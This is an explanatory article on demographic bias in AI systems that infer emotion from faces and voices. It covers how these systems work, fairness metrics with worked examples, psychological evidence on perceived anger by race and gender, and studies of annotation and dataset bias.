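# Demographic bias in AI systems that read emotion from faces and voices

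## How affect recognition works and what bias means in it

In affect recognition, software assigns an emotion, mood or attitude to a person based on observable signals, such as the face and voice. It is part of affective computing, a research field named after a 1995 paper by the computer scientist Rosalind Picard. Facial expression recognition (FER) uses images or video of faces, while speech emotion recognition (SER) uses the sound of a voice rather than the words.

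Both kinds of system learn from examples. People called annotators look at photographs or listen to recordings and assign each one an emotion, called its label. Training then adjusts the system until its outputs come close to these labels.

An emotion recognition system learns how faces look and voices sound to observers. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026), a review of 167 studies, distinguishes the expression a person displays from the emotion that person feels. It defines facial expression recognition (FER) as identifying the displayed expression. Psychologists disagree about how well an expression indicates what a person feels.

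### Emotion categories, action units and scales

Most face systems take their emotion categories from the psychologist Paul Ekman, who with Wallace Friesen proposed a small set of basic emotions that people everywhere would recognise from the face: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. Datasets often add a neutral category. Sorting faces into such categories was the main task in 104 of the 167 studies that Georgiou and colleagues reviewed. A system with only these seven categories has to put a bored or puzzled face into one of them.

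In 1978 Ekman and Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue of visible facial movements. Each movement of one muscle group is called an action unit and has a number. *Saliency-guided Emotion Modeling* (2025), a study of viewers' reactions to videos, includes AU12, the lip corner puller, and AU4, the brow lowerer. Psychologists have proposed combinations of action units that correspond to the basic emotions. Happiness is AU6 (raised cheeks) with AU12, and anger is AU4 with AU5 (raised upper eyelids), AU7 (tightened lower eyelids) and AU23 (tightened lips). A system can report only the movements or translate them into an emotion. The translation is an interpretation, since people also lower their brows in bright sunlight.

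The main alternative to sorting emotions into categories is to rate them on two scales, valence and arousal. *OpenAHBU* (2026), a paper on an open-source toolkit for analysing facial behaviour, defines valence as how negative or positive a state is, and arousal as its degree of activation. Anger is unpleasant and intense, while sadness is unpleasant and usually subdued. The range of scores depends on the dataset. Every frame in AFEW-VA, a collection of clips from feature films, has a whole-number score from −10 to 10, while other collections use scores from −1 to 1. For a collection of video chats, annotators recorded their impressions with a joystick, in separate passes for valence and arousal.

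Scales can represent mild and mixed expressions that a list of categories cannot, but they do not always distinguish one emotion from another. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and intense, so they can receive similar scores.

### From a photograph to a score

A face system works in stages, and an error at one stage passes to the next. First, a detector finds the face and draws a box around it. Georgiou and colleagues describe MTCNN, a chain of three neural networks, as the default detector for photographs taken outside the laboratory. MTCNN also locates five landmarks: the two eyes, the nose and the two corners of the mouth.

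Face detectors miss some faces. The *detect-faces* reference page for Rekognition, a face-analysis service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), warns that the algorithm works best on frontal faces and might not detect faces that are turned away or obscured. A missed face receives no emotion score, so it is left out of any error count that includes only scored faces. This omission matters if the detector misses one group more often than another.

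The software then aligns the face, using the landmarks to rotate, shift and scale it until the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. Some programs use five landmarks, others 68 or more. Alignment is meant to remove the effect of head position, so that a tilted head is not mistaken for a changed expression. The software may also even out the lighting, because a network can otherwise learn to treat shadows as part of an expression. It then resizes the face to a fixed grid, often 112 × 112 or 224 × 224 pixels.

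The aligned image enters a neural network, which converts its pixels into a list of numbers called features. Before about 2013, engineers designed the features by hand, with formulas for texture, edges and the distances between landmarks. Networks now learn them from the training examples. In the review by Georgiou and colleagues, convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, accounted for 73% of the studies up to 2022 but only about a third of those from 2023 onwards. Many newer designs use transformers, which relate distant parts of the face to one another, and some connect images with language. Because all these designs learn their features from the training set, a network can come to depend on skin tone or age if either helps to predict the labels there.

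The last layer of the network produces one number, z, for each emotion. A function named softmax then converts these numbers into scores:

score for anger = exp(z for anger) ÷ sum of exp(z) over all the emotions

The emotion scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so the score for anger can rise only if the score for another emotion falls. During training, the program compares the scores for each image with its label and slightly changes the network's weights to bring the two closer, repeating this over many thousands of images. A system for valence and arousal outputs two numbers instead of a score for each emotion.

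Accuracy in this field means agreement with the labels, and it varies widely with the test set. Georgiou and colleagues report that POSTER++, a recent network, matched the label for 92.21% of faces in RAF-DB and 67.49% in the seven-category version of AffectNet, both public collections of photographs. A vendor's accuracy figure is of little use unless the vendor also names the test set.

### From a recording to a score

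A recording begins as a waveform, a series of numbers that tracks air pressure many thousands of times a second. The older method computes an emotion score from features that engineers choose. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) names speech rate, fundamental frequency (heard as pitch) and intensity (heard as loudness). Spectral features describe how the sound's energy is spread across low and high frequencies, which partly determines whether a voice seems harsh or breathy. The software passes these measurements to a classifier, a program that has learned which combinations go with which labels. No set of features has proved best for all purposes. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026) attributes this to differences between speakers, in what they say and in how fast they say it.

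Newer systems start from a large speech model already trained on recordings without emotion labels. One of the best known, wav2vec 2.0, uses a convolutional network to encode the raw audio and a transformer to relate each moment to the rest of the recording (*Efficient Finetuning for Dimensional Speech Emotion Recognition in the Age of Transformers*, 2025). Its features outperform traditional hand-made ones.

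*TTS-CtrlNet* (2025), a paper on synthetic speech, describes how developers adapt a speech model to recognize emotion. They pass the whole utterance through the model, which returns a sequence of features. They then average the sequence into a single list of numbers and train a small additional layer to predict the emotion label from that list. Because of the averaging, a caller who begins calmly and ends by shouting gets only one label for the whole utterance.

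*Usefulness of Emotional Prosody in Neural Machine Translation* (2024) describes a model that rates speech on arousal (intensity), valence (pleasantness) and dominance (how much control the speaker seems to have). On MSP-Podcast, a collection of podcast speech, the model's developers reported agreement with human labels of 0.744 for arousal, 0.655 for dominance and 0.638 for valence, where 1 is an exact match. Joy and anger can both make speech fast and loud, which may be why the model judged arousal better than valence.

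The definition of SER separates the sound of a voice from the words, but the models do not separate them cleanly. According to *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict*, models such as Whisper, which learned from speech paired with text, tend to follow the literal meaning of a sentence over its tone. Other pretrained models mix the tone with the speech sounds. In *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of more than 400 studies, Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) point out that a voice carries the words, the speaker's identity, the accent and the emotion in one continuous signal. An engineer therefore cannot simply cut the accent out of a recording.

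Some systems use the face and voice together. Georgiou and colleagues cite a video model, MMA-DFER, that scored 67.15% with images alone and 77.92% with images and sound.

### What the customer receives

A company that buys affect recognition usually sends a file or live stream to the vendor's servers and gets back structured data. AWS's Rekognition, for example, returns one entry for each face. According to AWS's *DetectFaces*, each entry includes emotions alongside attributes such as an estimated age range and whether the person has a beard. AWS's *Emotion* gives the permitted values, which include all six of Ekman's basic emotions: happy, sad, angry, confused, disgusted, surprised, calm, fear and unknown, each with a confidence from 0 to 100. AWS warns customers that the result is not a determination of the person's internal emotional state and that they should not use it as one.

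Google's equivalent rates emotions in words rather than in numbers, as Amazon's does. The sample response in Google Cloud's *Detecting faces* rates joy as "very likely" and both sorrow and anger as "very unlikely". It also gives a confidence of 0.93 for detecting the face, but only 0.58 for the landmarks. A customer who reads only the joy rating would not know that the landmarks were uncertain.

Hume AI, which specialises in measuring expression, offers a much longer list. According to its *Expression Measurement API*, the service can return scores from 0 to 1 for up to 415 expressions and 190 qualities of voice in each window of speech. For each face, it covers 48 expressions and 27 descriptions, such as a smile. The *Expression Measurement API FAQ*, written for a version of the service that closed in June 2026, explained a score as the likelihood that an average human perceiver would use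 that emotion to describe the expression. It added that the scores do not directly measure what someone is experiencing.

The customer decides how to use the scores. A call centre might average each employee's scores over a month, or it might alert a supervisor whenever the anger score passes a threshold, such as 0.5. The choice of threshold has a large effect on the errors. A low threshold catches more angry callers but also flags more people who are not angry.

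Developers and vendors propose many uses for affect recognition. In health care, FER can help assess pain, depression and autism. Carmakers can use it to watch for tired or distracted drivers, and schools can use it to estimate whether pupils are engaged. Georgiou and colleagues also list surveillance, lie detection, advertising research, games and robots. On its product page, *Turn human expression into measurements your AI can use*, Hume AI suggests measuring vocal expression across job interviews, finding the moments when a sales call changes tone, and guiding the replies of automated voice agents.

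### Bias as a measurable property

An affect recognition system is biased if its outputs differ systematically between demographic groups for people who have the same label or show the same expression. An auditor can measure this difference without knowing whether expressions are good evidence of feeling. Showing that anyone has lost a job or a school place because of this bias also requires evidence about what people did with the scores.

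A hypothetical system sorts faces into angry and not angry. Groups A and B each have 1,000 faces labeled "not angry" and 100 labeled "angry". In each group, the system finds 80 of the 100 angry faces. It also classifies 30 of the non-angry faces as angry in group A and 60 in group B.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the label, is 95.5% for A and 92.7% for B. Both figures look respectable, and the difference looks small. The false-anger rate is more informative for a person who is not angry:

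false-anger rate = non-angry faces the system calls angry ÷ all non-angry faces

The false-anger rate is 3% for group A and 6% for group B, so a non-angry person in group B is twice as likely to be labelled angry. An "angry" verdict is also less reliable to the system's user when the person is in group B. It is right 73% of the time in group A (80 out of 110) and 57% of the time in group B (80 out of 140). The false-anger rate does not count angry faces that the system misses, which would matter more if the purpose were to notice distress.

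An error-rate gap compares two groups on any one error:

error-rate gap = error rate in B − error rate in A

Here the gap in false anger is 3 percentage points. Auditors should report the two rates as well as the gap, because a gap of 3 points could also be the difference between 40% and 43%, which is a very different situation. A smaller sample also makes the estimated gap less precise. With 1,000 non-angry faces in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 1.2 to 4.8 points. With 100 in each group and the same rates, it would be about −2.7 to 8.7 points, so the auditor could not rule out that the two rates are equal.

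Equalised odds is a stricter test, because it covers every kind of error at once. For each label and each verdict, it requires that

P(verdict | label, group A) = P(verdict | label, group B)

where P( … | … ) is the probability of the first item given the others. The example passes on the angry faces, since the system finds 80% of them in both groups, and fails on the others, at 3% against 6%. An auditor who checked only the angry faces would find no bias at all. Researchers use the name equal opportunity for that weaker test.

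Demographic parity ignores the labels and compares how often each group gets the verdict:

P(angry verdict | group A) = P(angry verdict | group B)

The system labels 10.0% of group A and 12.7% of group B as angry. Parity can hold even when a system works badly for one group. Suppose the system found only 50 of the angry faces in group B and still labeled 60 of the non-angry ones as angry. It would then label 110 faces as angry in each group, which satisfies parity, but 60 of the 110 "angry" labels in group B would be wrong.

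Parity can also fail when the system has the same error rates in both groups. Suppose a third group, C, has 800 non-angry and 300 angry faces, and exactly the same error rates as group A.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry faces the system finds | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False-anger rate | 3% | 6% | 3% |
| Accuracy | 95.5% | 92.7% | 92.4% |
| All faces the system calls angry | 10.0% | 12.7% | 24.0% |
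| "Angry" verdicts that are right | 73% | 57% | 91% |
| F1 for anger | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.85 |

Groups A and C satisfy equalised odds, yet the system calls more than twice as many people angry in C as in A. Its accuracy is slightly lower for C than for B, although a non-angry person in C is half as likely to be wrongly called angry as one in B. Lin and colleagues set out the general rule that if anger is more common in one group than in another, and the verdicts carry any information about the labels, a system cannot satisfy both equalised odds and demographic parity, so someone has to choose between them. They note that emotional expressiveness differs between cultures, so enforcing demographic parity can penalise real differences.

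F1 is a common summary in research on emotion recognition. It combines the share of angry faces that the system finds with the share of its "angry" verdicts that are right:

F1 = 2 × correct angry verdicts ÷ (2 × correct angry verdicts + false angry verdicts + angry faces missed)

F1 differs by about 0.10 between A and B, but we can't tell from this difference which type of error is responsible. If the system had called only 30 non-angry faces in group B angry, but had found only 65 of the 100 angry ones, F1 for B would still be 0.67. F1 also changes with the number of angry faces in the group, which is why it is higher for C.

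The measures so far count verdicts, and many customers use the scores themselves. A score shift is a systematic difference between groups in the score for the same expression:

score shift = average score in B − average score in A, for the same expression

If the threshold for anger is 0.5, a shift in the score from 0.47 to 0.52 changes the classification. A shift from 0.10 to 0.15 does not, but it still raises the monthly average of every employee in the group. A group average can also hide a large shift for a few people. The harder problem is getting the same expression from members of two groups. An auditor can match photographs from the two groups, or use voice conversion to make a speaker sound like a member of another group. Lin and colleagues caution that voice conversion changes more than the speaker's apparent group and leaves traces in the audio, and a system may be reacting to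 those traces.

Any fairness measure that counts a system's decisions depends on the threshold used to make them. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that moving the threshold can reverse a conclusion about fairness, so a result at 0.5 may not hold at 0.8. Withholding a person's demographic group from the system does not prevent bias, because accent and voice quality often reveal the group.

All the measures that compare verdicts with labels also assume that the labels are right. Lin and colleagues warn that any bias in the annotations passes directly into the assessment of fairness. Suppose the annotators had also mislabelled as angry 30 of the 60 non-angry faces in group B that the system got wrong. Group B would then have 970 non-angry faces on record, 30 of which the system called angry. Its false-anger rate would be 3.1%, and the gap with group A would nearly disappear, even though the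 same 60 people had received the wrong verdict.

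## Emotion labels and the people who assign them

In most large datasets, strangers assign the emotion labels used to measure accuracy and fairness. *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (Chen and Joo, 2021) reports that about 40 annotators labelled each photograph in RAF-DB. For AffectNet, annotators labelled about 420,000 photographs by hand, and a neural network trained on those labels then labelled roughly 550,000 more, with an average accuracy of 65%. None of these labels were based on knowledge of what the people in the photographs felt. Similarly, annotators of voice recordings can judge only how angry a speaker sounds.

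*Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) criticizes researchers for confusing several questions about expressions, including what faces people make, how accurately observers infer feelings from them, and how observers respond to the look of a face, whatever the person feels. Annotators' labels are evidence only about the last of these.

Emotion categories are popular because annotators can assign them quickly and without special training. In *Female, white, 27?*, Pahl, Rieger and colleagues (2022) regard these labels as subjective ratings that depend on the annotators' backgrounds and interpretations. Coding action units is more objective, but it requires trained coders, and Pahl and colleagues estimate that it takes up to 30 minutes for one minute of video.

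### Acted, induced and reported emotion

Researchers can avoid guessing what people feel by telling them which emotion to show. The instruction then becomes the label, and researchers can collect the same number of examples for every emotion. The widely used CK+ dataset consists of acted expressions. But an instruction to look sad does not make anyone sad, and its wording may affect the face people make. Many studies gave ordinary people or amateur actors a short prompt, such as the news that a cousin has just died. According to Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements*, such prompts lead people to use stereotypes, like a frown for sadness. A system that learns from these faces may do well on other posed faces and badly on people who are not acting.

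Another method is to provoke an emotion and film the reaction. The DISFA dataset, for example, contains recordings of people watching a four-minute video. These reactions are spontaneous, but someone still has to decide which emotion each one shows. A clip chosen to frighten viewers will amuse some of them. Pahl and colleagues point out that even in a controlled setting, researchers cannot be certain that the clip had the intended effect.

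Researchers can also ask people what they feel, which comes closest to labelling the feeling itself. But people may not notice an emotion or may lack the words for it, and researchers cannot ask the millions of people whose photographs came from the web. Bodily measurements do not solve the problem either. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) found no bodily measure that consistently distinguishes one emotion from another. Blood pressure, for instance, can rise, fall or stay the same when a person is angry. Every available label therefore depends at some point on the judgement of the person feeling the emotion, an observer or the researcher.

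### Whether faces reveal feelings

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues from psychology, neuroscience and computer science set out to test what they call the common view, that certain facial movements reveal certain emotions. Their review covered more than 1,000 published findings on Ekman's six basic emotions. They asked whether the proposed expressions were reliable and specific. For anger and scowling, these terms correspond to two probabilities:

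reliability = P(scowl | angry)

specificity = P(no scowl | not angry)

They also asked whether the evidence holds across cultures and situations, which they call generalisability.

The review concluded that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but that the link is too weak and variable for anyone to infer the emotion with confidence. Barrett says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* that angry people scowl about 25% of the time on average. At other times they may cry, smile, or widen their eyes and gasp. People also scowl when concentrating or when they have a stomach ache.

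Suppose that people are angry in 100 of 1,000 filmed moments, and that they scowl in 25 of those 100 and in 45 (5%) of the other 900. A face system that detected scowls without error and labeled each one anger would be right in 25 of 70 cases, or 36%, and would miss 75 of the 100 angry moments. Better cameras and larger networks would not help, because the system already makes no mistakes in detecting scowls.

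Many researchers who defend the link between faces and emotions hold a more flexible version of the common view. In the basic-emotion approach, each emotion has a typical set of facial movements, called a prototype, and real expressions vary around it. An angry person may smile to be polite or to hide the anger. Cultures may also have their own "dialects" of expression. Barrett and colleagues describe rival theories in which this variation is part of the emotion itself. On these theories, an angry person who needs to win someone over may smile because smiling works better than scowling. Both sides agree that expressions vary, but they disagree about whether a prototype underlies the variation. Barrett and colleagues quote a 2017 paper by Keltner and Cordaro, who take the basic-emotion approach, as saying that no set of muscle movements corresponds one to one with every experience of an emotion.

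Dacher Keltner, Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter and Jessica Tracy also replied to the review. According to the Association for Psychological Science, they argued that most scientists consider facial expressions meaningful even if they do not match six basic emotions one to one. They proposed also measuring head movements, the voice and the body, so that researchers could recognise expressions such as an embarrassed smile.

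Later evidence supports the view that facial expressions of emotion are partly universal. For *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), researchers showed 2,185 emotional videos to people in North America, Europe and Japan and recorded their facial responses and reported feelings. The participants reported at least 21 distinct kinds of emotional experience. The average facial response to a video predicted the average reported feeling with high accuracy. Facial movements had largely the same meaning across the cultures, though many expressions were subtler in Japan.

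This is a strong result about averages. Averaging over many viewers cancels out much of the difference between individuals, which the same study found to be large. An employer who scores one applicant's face can't rely on such an average.

In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) studied photographs of professional actors responding to detailed scenarios. The actors made varied faces for the same emotion, and the link between emotion and face was at best moderately reliable and specific. Other participants judged the photographs differently when they could also read the scenario, information that annotators labelling a cropped face do not have.

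Evolutionary theorists have also narrowed their claims. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* includes fear, anger and joy among the emotions with a facial expression, but finds no unique expression for jealousy, envy or regret. Pride and shame seem to show in the body, not the face. On this account, an emotion can have evolved without having a universal facial expression.

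Faces carry some information about emotion, but neither side of the dispute gives companies good reason to treat a single scowl as proof of anger.

### Why weak validity and group bias are different faults

A system can have a validity problem, meaning that it misreads people's feelings, without being biased against any group. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 job applicants each. Nobody in either group is angry, but 200 people in each are scowling in concentration. If the system labels half of the scowling faces angry, it misjudges 100 people in each group.

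Suppose the system learned from annotators who read a scowl as anger more readily in group B. It still calls half of the scowling faces in group A angry, but 80% of those in group B, so it misjudges 100 people in group A and 160 in group B. The faults compound because a scowl is ambiguous enough for annotators' expectations to influence how they label it. Removing the annotation bias would reduce the errors in group B to 100, but the system would still misjudge 200 people across the two groups, all of whom would have a legitimate complaint.

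Even if every label correctly recorded what a person felt, a system could still make more errors for a group that was rare in its training data. Facial expressions may also reflect feelings more reliably in some groups than in others. If people in one culture show anger more subtly, a system that uses one threshold for everyone will miss their anger more often, even when every annotator is impartial.

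### Race and perceived anger

Psychologists studied whether observers see more anger in Black faces long before companies sold affect recognition. *Facing Prejudice* (Hugenberg and Bodenhausen, 2003) has one of the best-controlled designs. It used computer animations of two facial structures, each made in one version with a Black man's skin tone and hair and another with a White man's. The facial movements were identical in both versions, so a difference in expression could not explain a difference in judgement.

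In the first experiment, 24 European American students watched the faces change from hostile to happy over 16 seconds and pressed a key when the initial expression had gone. They then took the Implicit Association Test, which measures how much longer a person takes to sort words when Black names share a key with pleasant words rather than unpleasant ones. Students who scored higher on this measure of implicit prejudice saw anger last longer on the Black faces (standardised coefficient 0.46). The coefficient for the White faces was 0.09, which was not statistically significant.

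Those students might simply have been slower to process Black faces. The second experiment tested this explanation on 24 other students, using faces that changed from neutral to hostile. Students with higher prejudice scores now pressed the key earlier for Black faces (−0.42), which slow processing cannot explain. The students' openly stated racial attitudes did not predict their responses in either experiment.

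The samples were small. With 24 people, a correlation of 0.46 is compatible with a true value from about 0.07 to 0.73. The finding also concerns differences between observers, so it does not show that the average student saw more anger in the Black faces.

North Carolina State University's *Prospective Teachers More Likely to View Black Faces Than White Faces* describes a preliminary study by Amy Halberstadt and colleagues. They asked 40 undergraduates who planned to become schoolteachers to name the emotions in photographs of 20 Black and White adults. On average, the students were about three times as likely to mistakenly see anger in a Black face as in a White one, and 1.5 times as likely to name the emotion correctly when the face was White.

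In a separate task, the students watched videos of Black and White boys misbehaving at school, for example by throwing away another child's work. They rated the Black boys' hostility at 3.37 on average and the White boys' at 2.12, on a scale from 1 to 5. The gap is large, but the videos showed only four boys, so differences between the individual performances may account for some of it. Halberstadt said it was not yet known whether such perceptions affect how teachers discipline Black pupils.

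Other experiments have given mixed results. Li, Rawal and colleagues (2023), in *Masking our emotions*, asked 116 adults to name the emotion in photographs of Black and White actors, half of them with medical masks added. The participants recognised anger less accurately in Black actors but mistakenly labelled White actors "angry" more often, the opposite of Halberstadt's result. They also rated Black actors' anger as more intense, and masks widened this difference.

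In *The effects of race, gender, and alcohol cues on anger perception*, Summerell, Shuttleworth and colleagues (2025) blended photographs of faces in steps from neutral to angry, so they knew how much anger each image contained. Participants overestimated anger more for Black individuals than for White individuals, but when they judged crowds of 12 faces, they overestimated it more for White crowds. The result for individuals matters more here because face systems usually score one face at a time.

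Two further studies found little sign of an anger bias. In *Race Guides Attention in Visual Search*, 78 participants found angry Black faces among other faces no faster than angry White ones, although on average they showed the usual implicit association between Black people and negative words. This result does not directly contradict Halberstadt's, because finding a face quickly is a different task from naming its emotion. White participants in *The influence of face mask color on perceptions* also showed no clear anger bias, but they perceived happiness and sadness as more muted in a Black man than in a White man.

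The experiments show that race can change the emotion people see in a face. But the direction of the effect changes with the task and the photographs, so the experiments do not support a fixed correction, such as reducing every anger score for a Black face by a certain amount. Some of the disagreement between experiments probably comes from the actors, because most studies photograph different people for each group, and those people may differ in how well they pose. Hugenberg and Bodenhausen avoided this problem by using the same facial structures for both groups, but the faces were artificial.

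A face's expression can also affect which race people assign to it. Hugenberg and Bodenhausen (2004), in *Ambiguity in social categorization*, found that people with more implicit prejudice were more likely to classify a racially ambiguous face as Black when it looked hostile. An auditor who asks annotators to guess race from the same photographs may therefore get labels that depend on the expression.

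### Measuring annotation bias

Gender has a more consistent effect. People tend to see men as angrier than women, and women as happier than men. In *What's in a Face?*, participants who saw faces ranging from angry to happy were biased towards seeing the male faces as angrier. In the first experiment by Summerell and colleagues, participants overestimated men's anger slightly more than women's, by half a point on a scale from 1 to 50.

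Chen and Joo looked for the same tendency in the labels of public datasets. They could not simply count how many women had the label "happy", because the women in the photographs might really have been smiling more. They compared men and women who showed the same action units. In their definition, labels for happiness are free of annotation bias if

P(labelled happy | AU6, AU12, man) = P(labelled happy | AU6, AU12, woman)

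where AU6 is raised cheeks and AU12 is raised lip corners. A program called OpenFace detected the action units. Chen and Joo first tested it on 24,600 photographs that experts had coded by hand. Its accuracy for AU6 was 85.9% for men and 86.0% for women, and for AU12 it was 88.7% and 88.5%. The program made mistakes, but about equally often for each gender.

They then examined two laboratory collections, the Karolinska Directed Emotional Faces (KDEF) and the Chicago Face Database (CFD), and three collections from the web, ExpW, RAF-DB and AffectNet. The table gives the share of faces labeled happy among those with both raised cheeks and raised lip corners, and the share labeled angry among those with lowered brows (AU4).

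| Dataset | Happy, men | Happy, women | Angry, men | Angry, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF (laboratory) | 83.8% | 77.1% | 40.5% | 46.5% |
| CFD (laboratory) | 88.4% | 89.0% | 100% | 93.3% |
| ExpW (web) | 80.1% | 87.0% | 14.5% | 12.6% |
| RAF-DB (web) | 80.8% | 90.5% | 29.5% | 6.1% |
| AffectNet, labelled by hand | 77.8% | 86.0% | 28.7% | 11.2% |
| AffectNet, labelled by a network | 90.7% | 93.4% | 37.4% | 11.8% |

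In every web collection, women were significantly more likely than men to be labelled "happy" for the same two movements. In RAF-DB and AffectNet, men with lowered brows were far more likely than women with lowered brows to be labelled "angry". In ExpW, the difference for lowered brows was small and not significant, but it was significant for other movements associated with anger. The network that labelled the second part of AffectNet had learned the pattern from the hand-labelled part, so the bias spread to more than half a million further labels.

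Chen and Joo repeated the analysis with OpenFace's scores for the intensity of each movement, which would capture any broader smiles among the women in the web photographs that a yes-or-no code would hide. Gender still predicted the label "happy" in all the web data. The evidence for anger is weaker. OpenFace detected lowered brows less accurately in men than in women, so Chen and Joo had to set a separate threshold for each gender, and they had no expert codes against which to check OpenFace on two of the four movements in the anger prototype. They also compared faces on one movement at a time, so they did not account for other movements, such as tightened lips, that a man with lowered brows may also have had.

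Chen and Joo found no significant bias in the laboratory collections and suggest this is because experts vet the images. It may also be because people in these collections pose an expression on request, so the label largely follows the instruction. But the collections are small. Among CFD faces with raised lip corners but no raised cheeks, 48.7% of the women and 38.3% of the men were labeled "happy". That gap of about 10 points is as large as the one in ExpW, but it was not statistically significant with so few faces.

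Labels also differed by age. Among hand-labelled AffectNet faces with raised lip corners alone, 70.5% of people under 40 were labelled "happy", compared with 58.4% of older people. Chen and Joo found no evidence of a systematic difference by race, but most of the datasets were predominantly white, so the analysis had little power to detect one. They call for further analysis on more balanced data.

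### What a model learns from biased labels

To see whether a model picks up the bias, Chen and Joo trained a network on ExpW to recognise happiness and tested it on CFD photographs. They chose the photographs so that 36.3% of each sex were happy. The network called 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men happy. They then changed some of the training labels at random until men and women with the same action units were labelled "happy" equally often. A network trained on the altered labels called 36.6% of the women and 36.0% of the men happy. The gap fell from 5.7 percentage points to 0.5, which is good evidence that the labels had caused most of it. In five separate training runs on smaller samples of the original data, the gap averaged 5.9 points but varied considerably.

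Chen and Joo could see the gap because their test set was balanced. A developer who tests a model on photographs from the same source as the training data may see nothing wrong. For example, suppose a test set contains 1,000 men and 1,000 women, all with raised cheeks and raised lip corners, and annotators have labelled them in the same proportions as in RAF-DB, with 808 of the men and 905 of the women called happy. A model that matches every label is 100% accurate for both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds, but it also labels 97 more women than men happy for the same expression.

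Suppose a second model treats the two groups alike and calls 905 people in each happy, including everyone the annotators labelled "happy". It disagrees with the labels for 97 men, so its measured accuracy falls to 95.2%. Its error rate is 51% among the 192 men labelled "not happy" and zero among the women with that label. A developer who trusted the labels would conclude that the second model was less accurate and biased, and would choose the first.

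## How unbalanced training images shape a face model

A face model can be biased even when every training image is labeled correctly, because it also learns from who appears under each label. In photographs from the web, men and women tend to appear under different emotion labels. If most of the angry faces in a training set belong to men, the model learns to associate looking male with anger.

### Two kinds of imbalance

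The table shows an invented training set of 2,000 photographs.

| Label | Men | Women | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 150 | 50 | 25% |
| Happy | 350 | 450 | 56% |
| Neutral | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

Men and women each make up half of this set, so it has no representational bias by gender, and a developer who checks only the totals in the bottom row will see no imbalance. The set still has stereotypical bias, because men account for three quarters of the angry faces and women for more than half of the happy ones.

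Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023), in *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias*, compared 17 measures of such imbalances, several of them from ecology. One that they recommend for representational bias is the effective number of species, which ecologists use to describe how varied a habitat is. For a dataset, it gives an effective number of demographic groups:

effective number of groups = exp(−Σ p ln p)

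where p is a group's share of the dataset and the sum runs over all the groups. Two equal groups give a value of 2. If men made up 90% of the photographs, the value would be 1.38, not much more than the value of 1 for a dataset of men alone.

To find out whether a particular group is over-represented within a particular label, they recommend Ducher's Z, a measure from biology. It compares the observed share of photographs that show group g and have label y with the share to expect if group and label were unrelated:

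expected share = p(g) × p(y)

where p(g) is the group's share of all the photographs and p(y) is the label's share. When the combination is more common than expected,

Z = (observed share − expected share) ÷ (largest possible share − expected share)

and when it is less common,

Z = (observed share − expected share) ÷ (expected share − smallest possible share)

The largest possible share is the smaller of p(g) and p(y). The smallest is p(g) + p(y) − 1, or 0 if that is negative. Z therefore runs from −1, when the combination is as rare as it can be, to 1, when it is as common as it can be, and 0 means no association. For angry men in the invented set, the observed share is 0.075, the expected share is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and the largest possible share is 0.1, so Z is 0.025 ÷ 0.05 = 0.5. For happy women, Z is 0.025 ÷ 0.2 = 0.125. Both groups have 50 more faces than expected, but Z is higher for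 angry men because the set has only 200 angry faces, compared with 800 happy ones.

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues applied the measures to 20 public datasets. Most of these have no demographic labels, so the researchers used FairFace, a program that guesses a person's apparent gender, race and age from a photograph and is most reliable for gender. The laboratory collections covered a narrow range of people, but most had little stereotypical bias because each person posed every emotion. The web collections covered more kinds of people but had more stereotypical bias, especially by gender. Every dataset had at least one of these two problems. Even ExpW, one of the least biased web collections, had far fewer East Asian and Indian faces labelled "angry" than expected, with Z at −0.45 or lower.

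### Experiments that change the proportions

When a model trained on a skewed dataset is biased, the bias may have other causes. To test whether the skew is responsible, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2022), in *Gender Stereotyping Impact in Facial Expression Recognition*, created the skew themselves. They started from FER+, a collection of about 32,000 small greyscale photographs from the web. Based on FairFace estimates, 50.1% of the faces in FER+ are female, compared with 36.3% of the angry faces and 61.3% of the happy ones.

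The researchers first discarded photographs until men and women were equally common under every label. They then removed the women from "angry" a fifth at a time until none were left, and shrank the other labels so that "angry" kept its share of the dataset. They did the same with the men, and repeated the procedure for "happy". For each condition, they trained a network ten times and tested it on the standard FER+ test set. They measured recall, the share of faces with a given label that the network classifies correctly. The table shows average recall for "angry" with training sets of about 9,500 photographs that differed only in the gender of the angry faces.

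| Angry faces in the training set | Angry men found | Angry women found |
|---|---|---|
| Men only | 81.3% | 51.9% |
| Half men, half women | 76.3% | 73.2% |
| Women only | 55.9% | 76.0% |

The largest gap, 29 percentage points, appeared when the training images included no angry women. Compared with balanced training, recall rose by 5 points for men and fell by 21 for women, so most of the gap came from the network missing more angry women. Skewing the "happy" images produced a smaller gap, which reached 15 points when all the happy training faces were women.

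Milder skews had no visible effect. For "angry", up to about a fifth of one gender's images could be removed, which leaves women with between 44% and 56% of the angry faces. For "happy", the limit was about two fifths, which leaves women with between 37.5% and 62.5% of the happy faces. By these limits, FER+ as published is too skewed for "angry" and just within the range for "happy". But a small bias could have gone unnoticed in this experiment, since even with balanced training, recall for "angry" was 3.1 points lower for women, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points.

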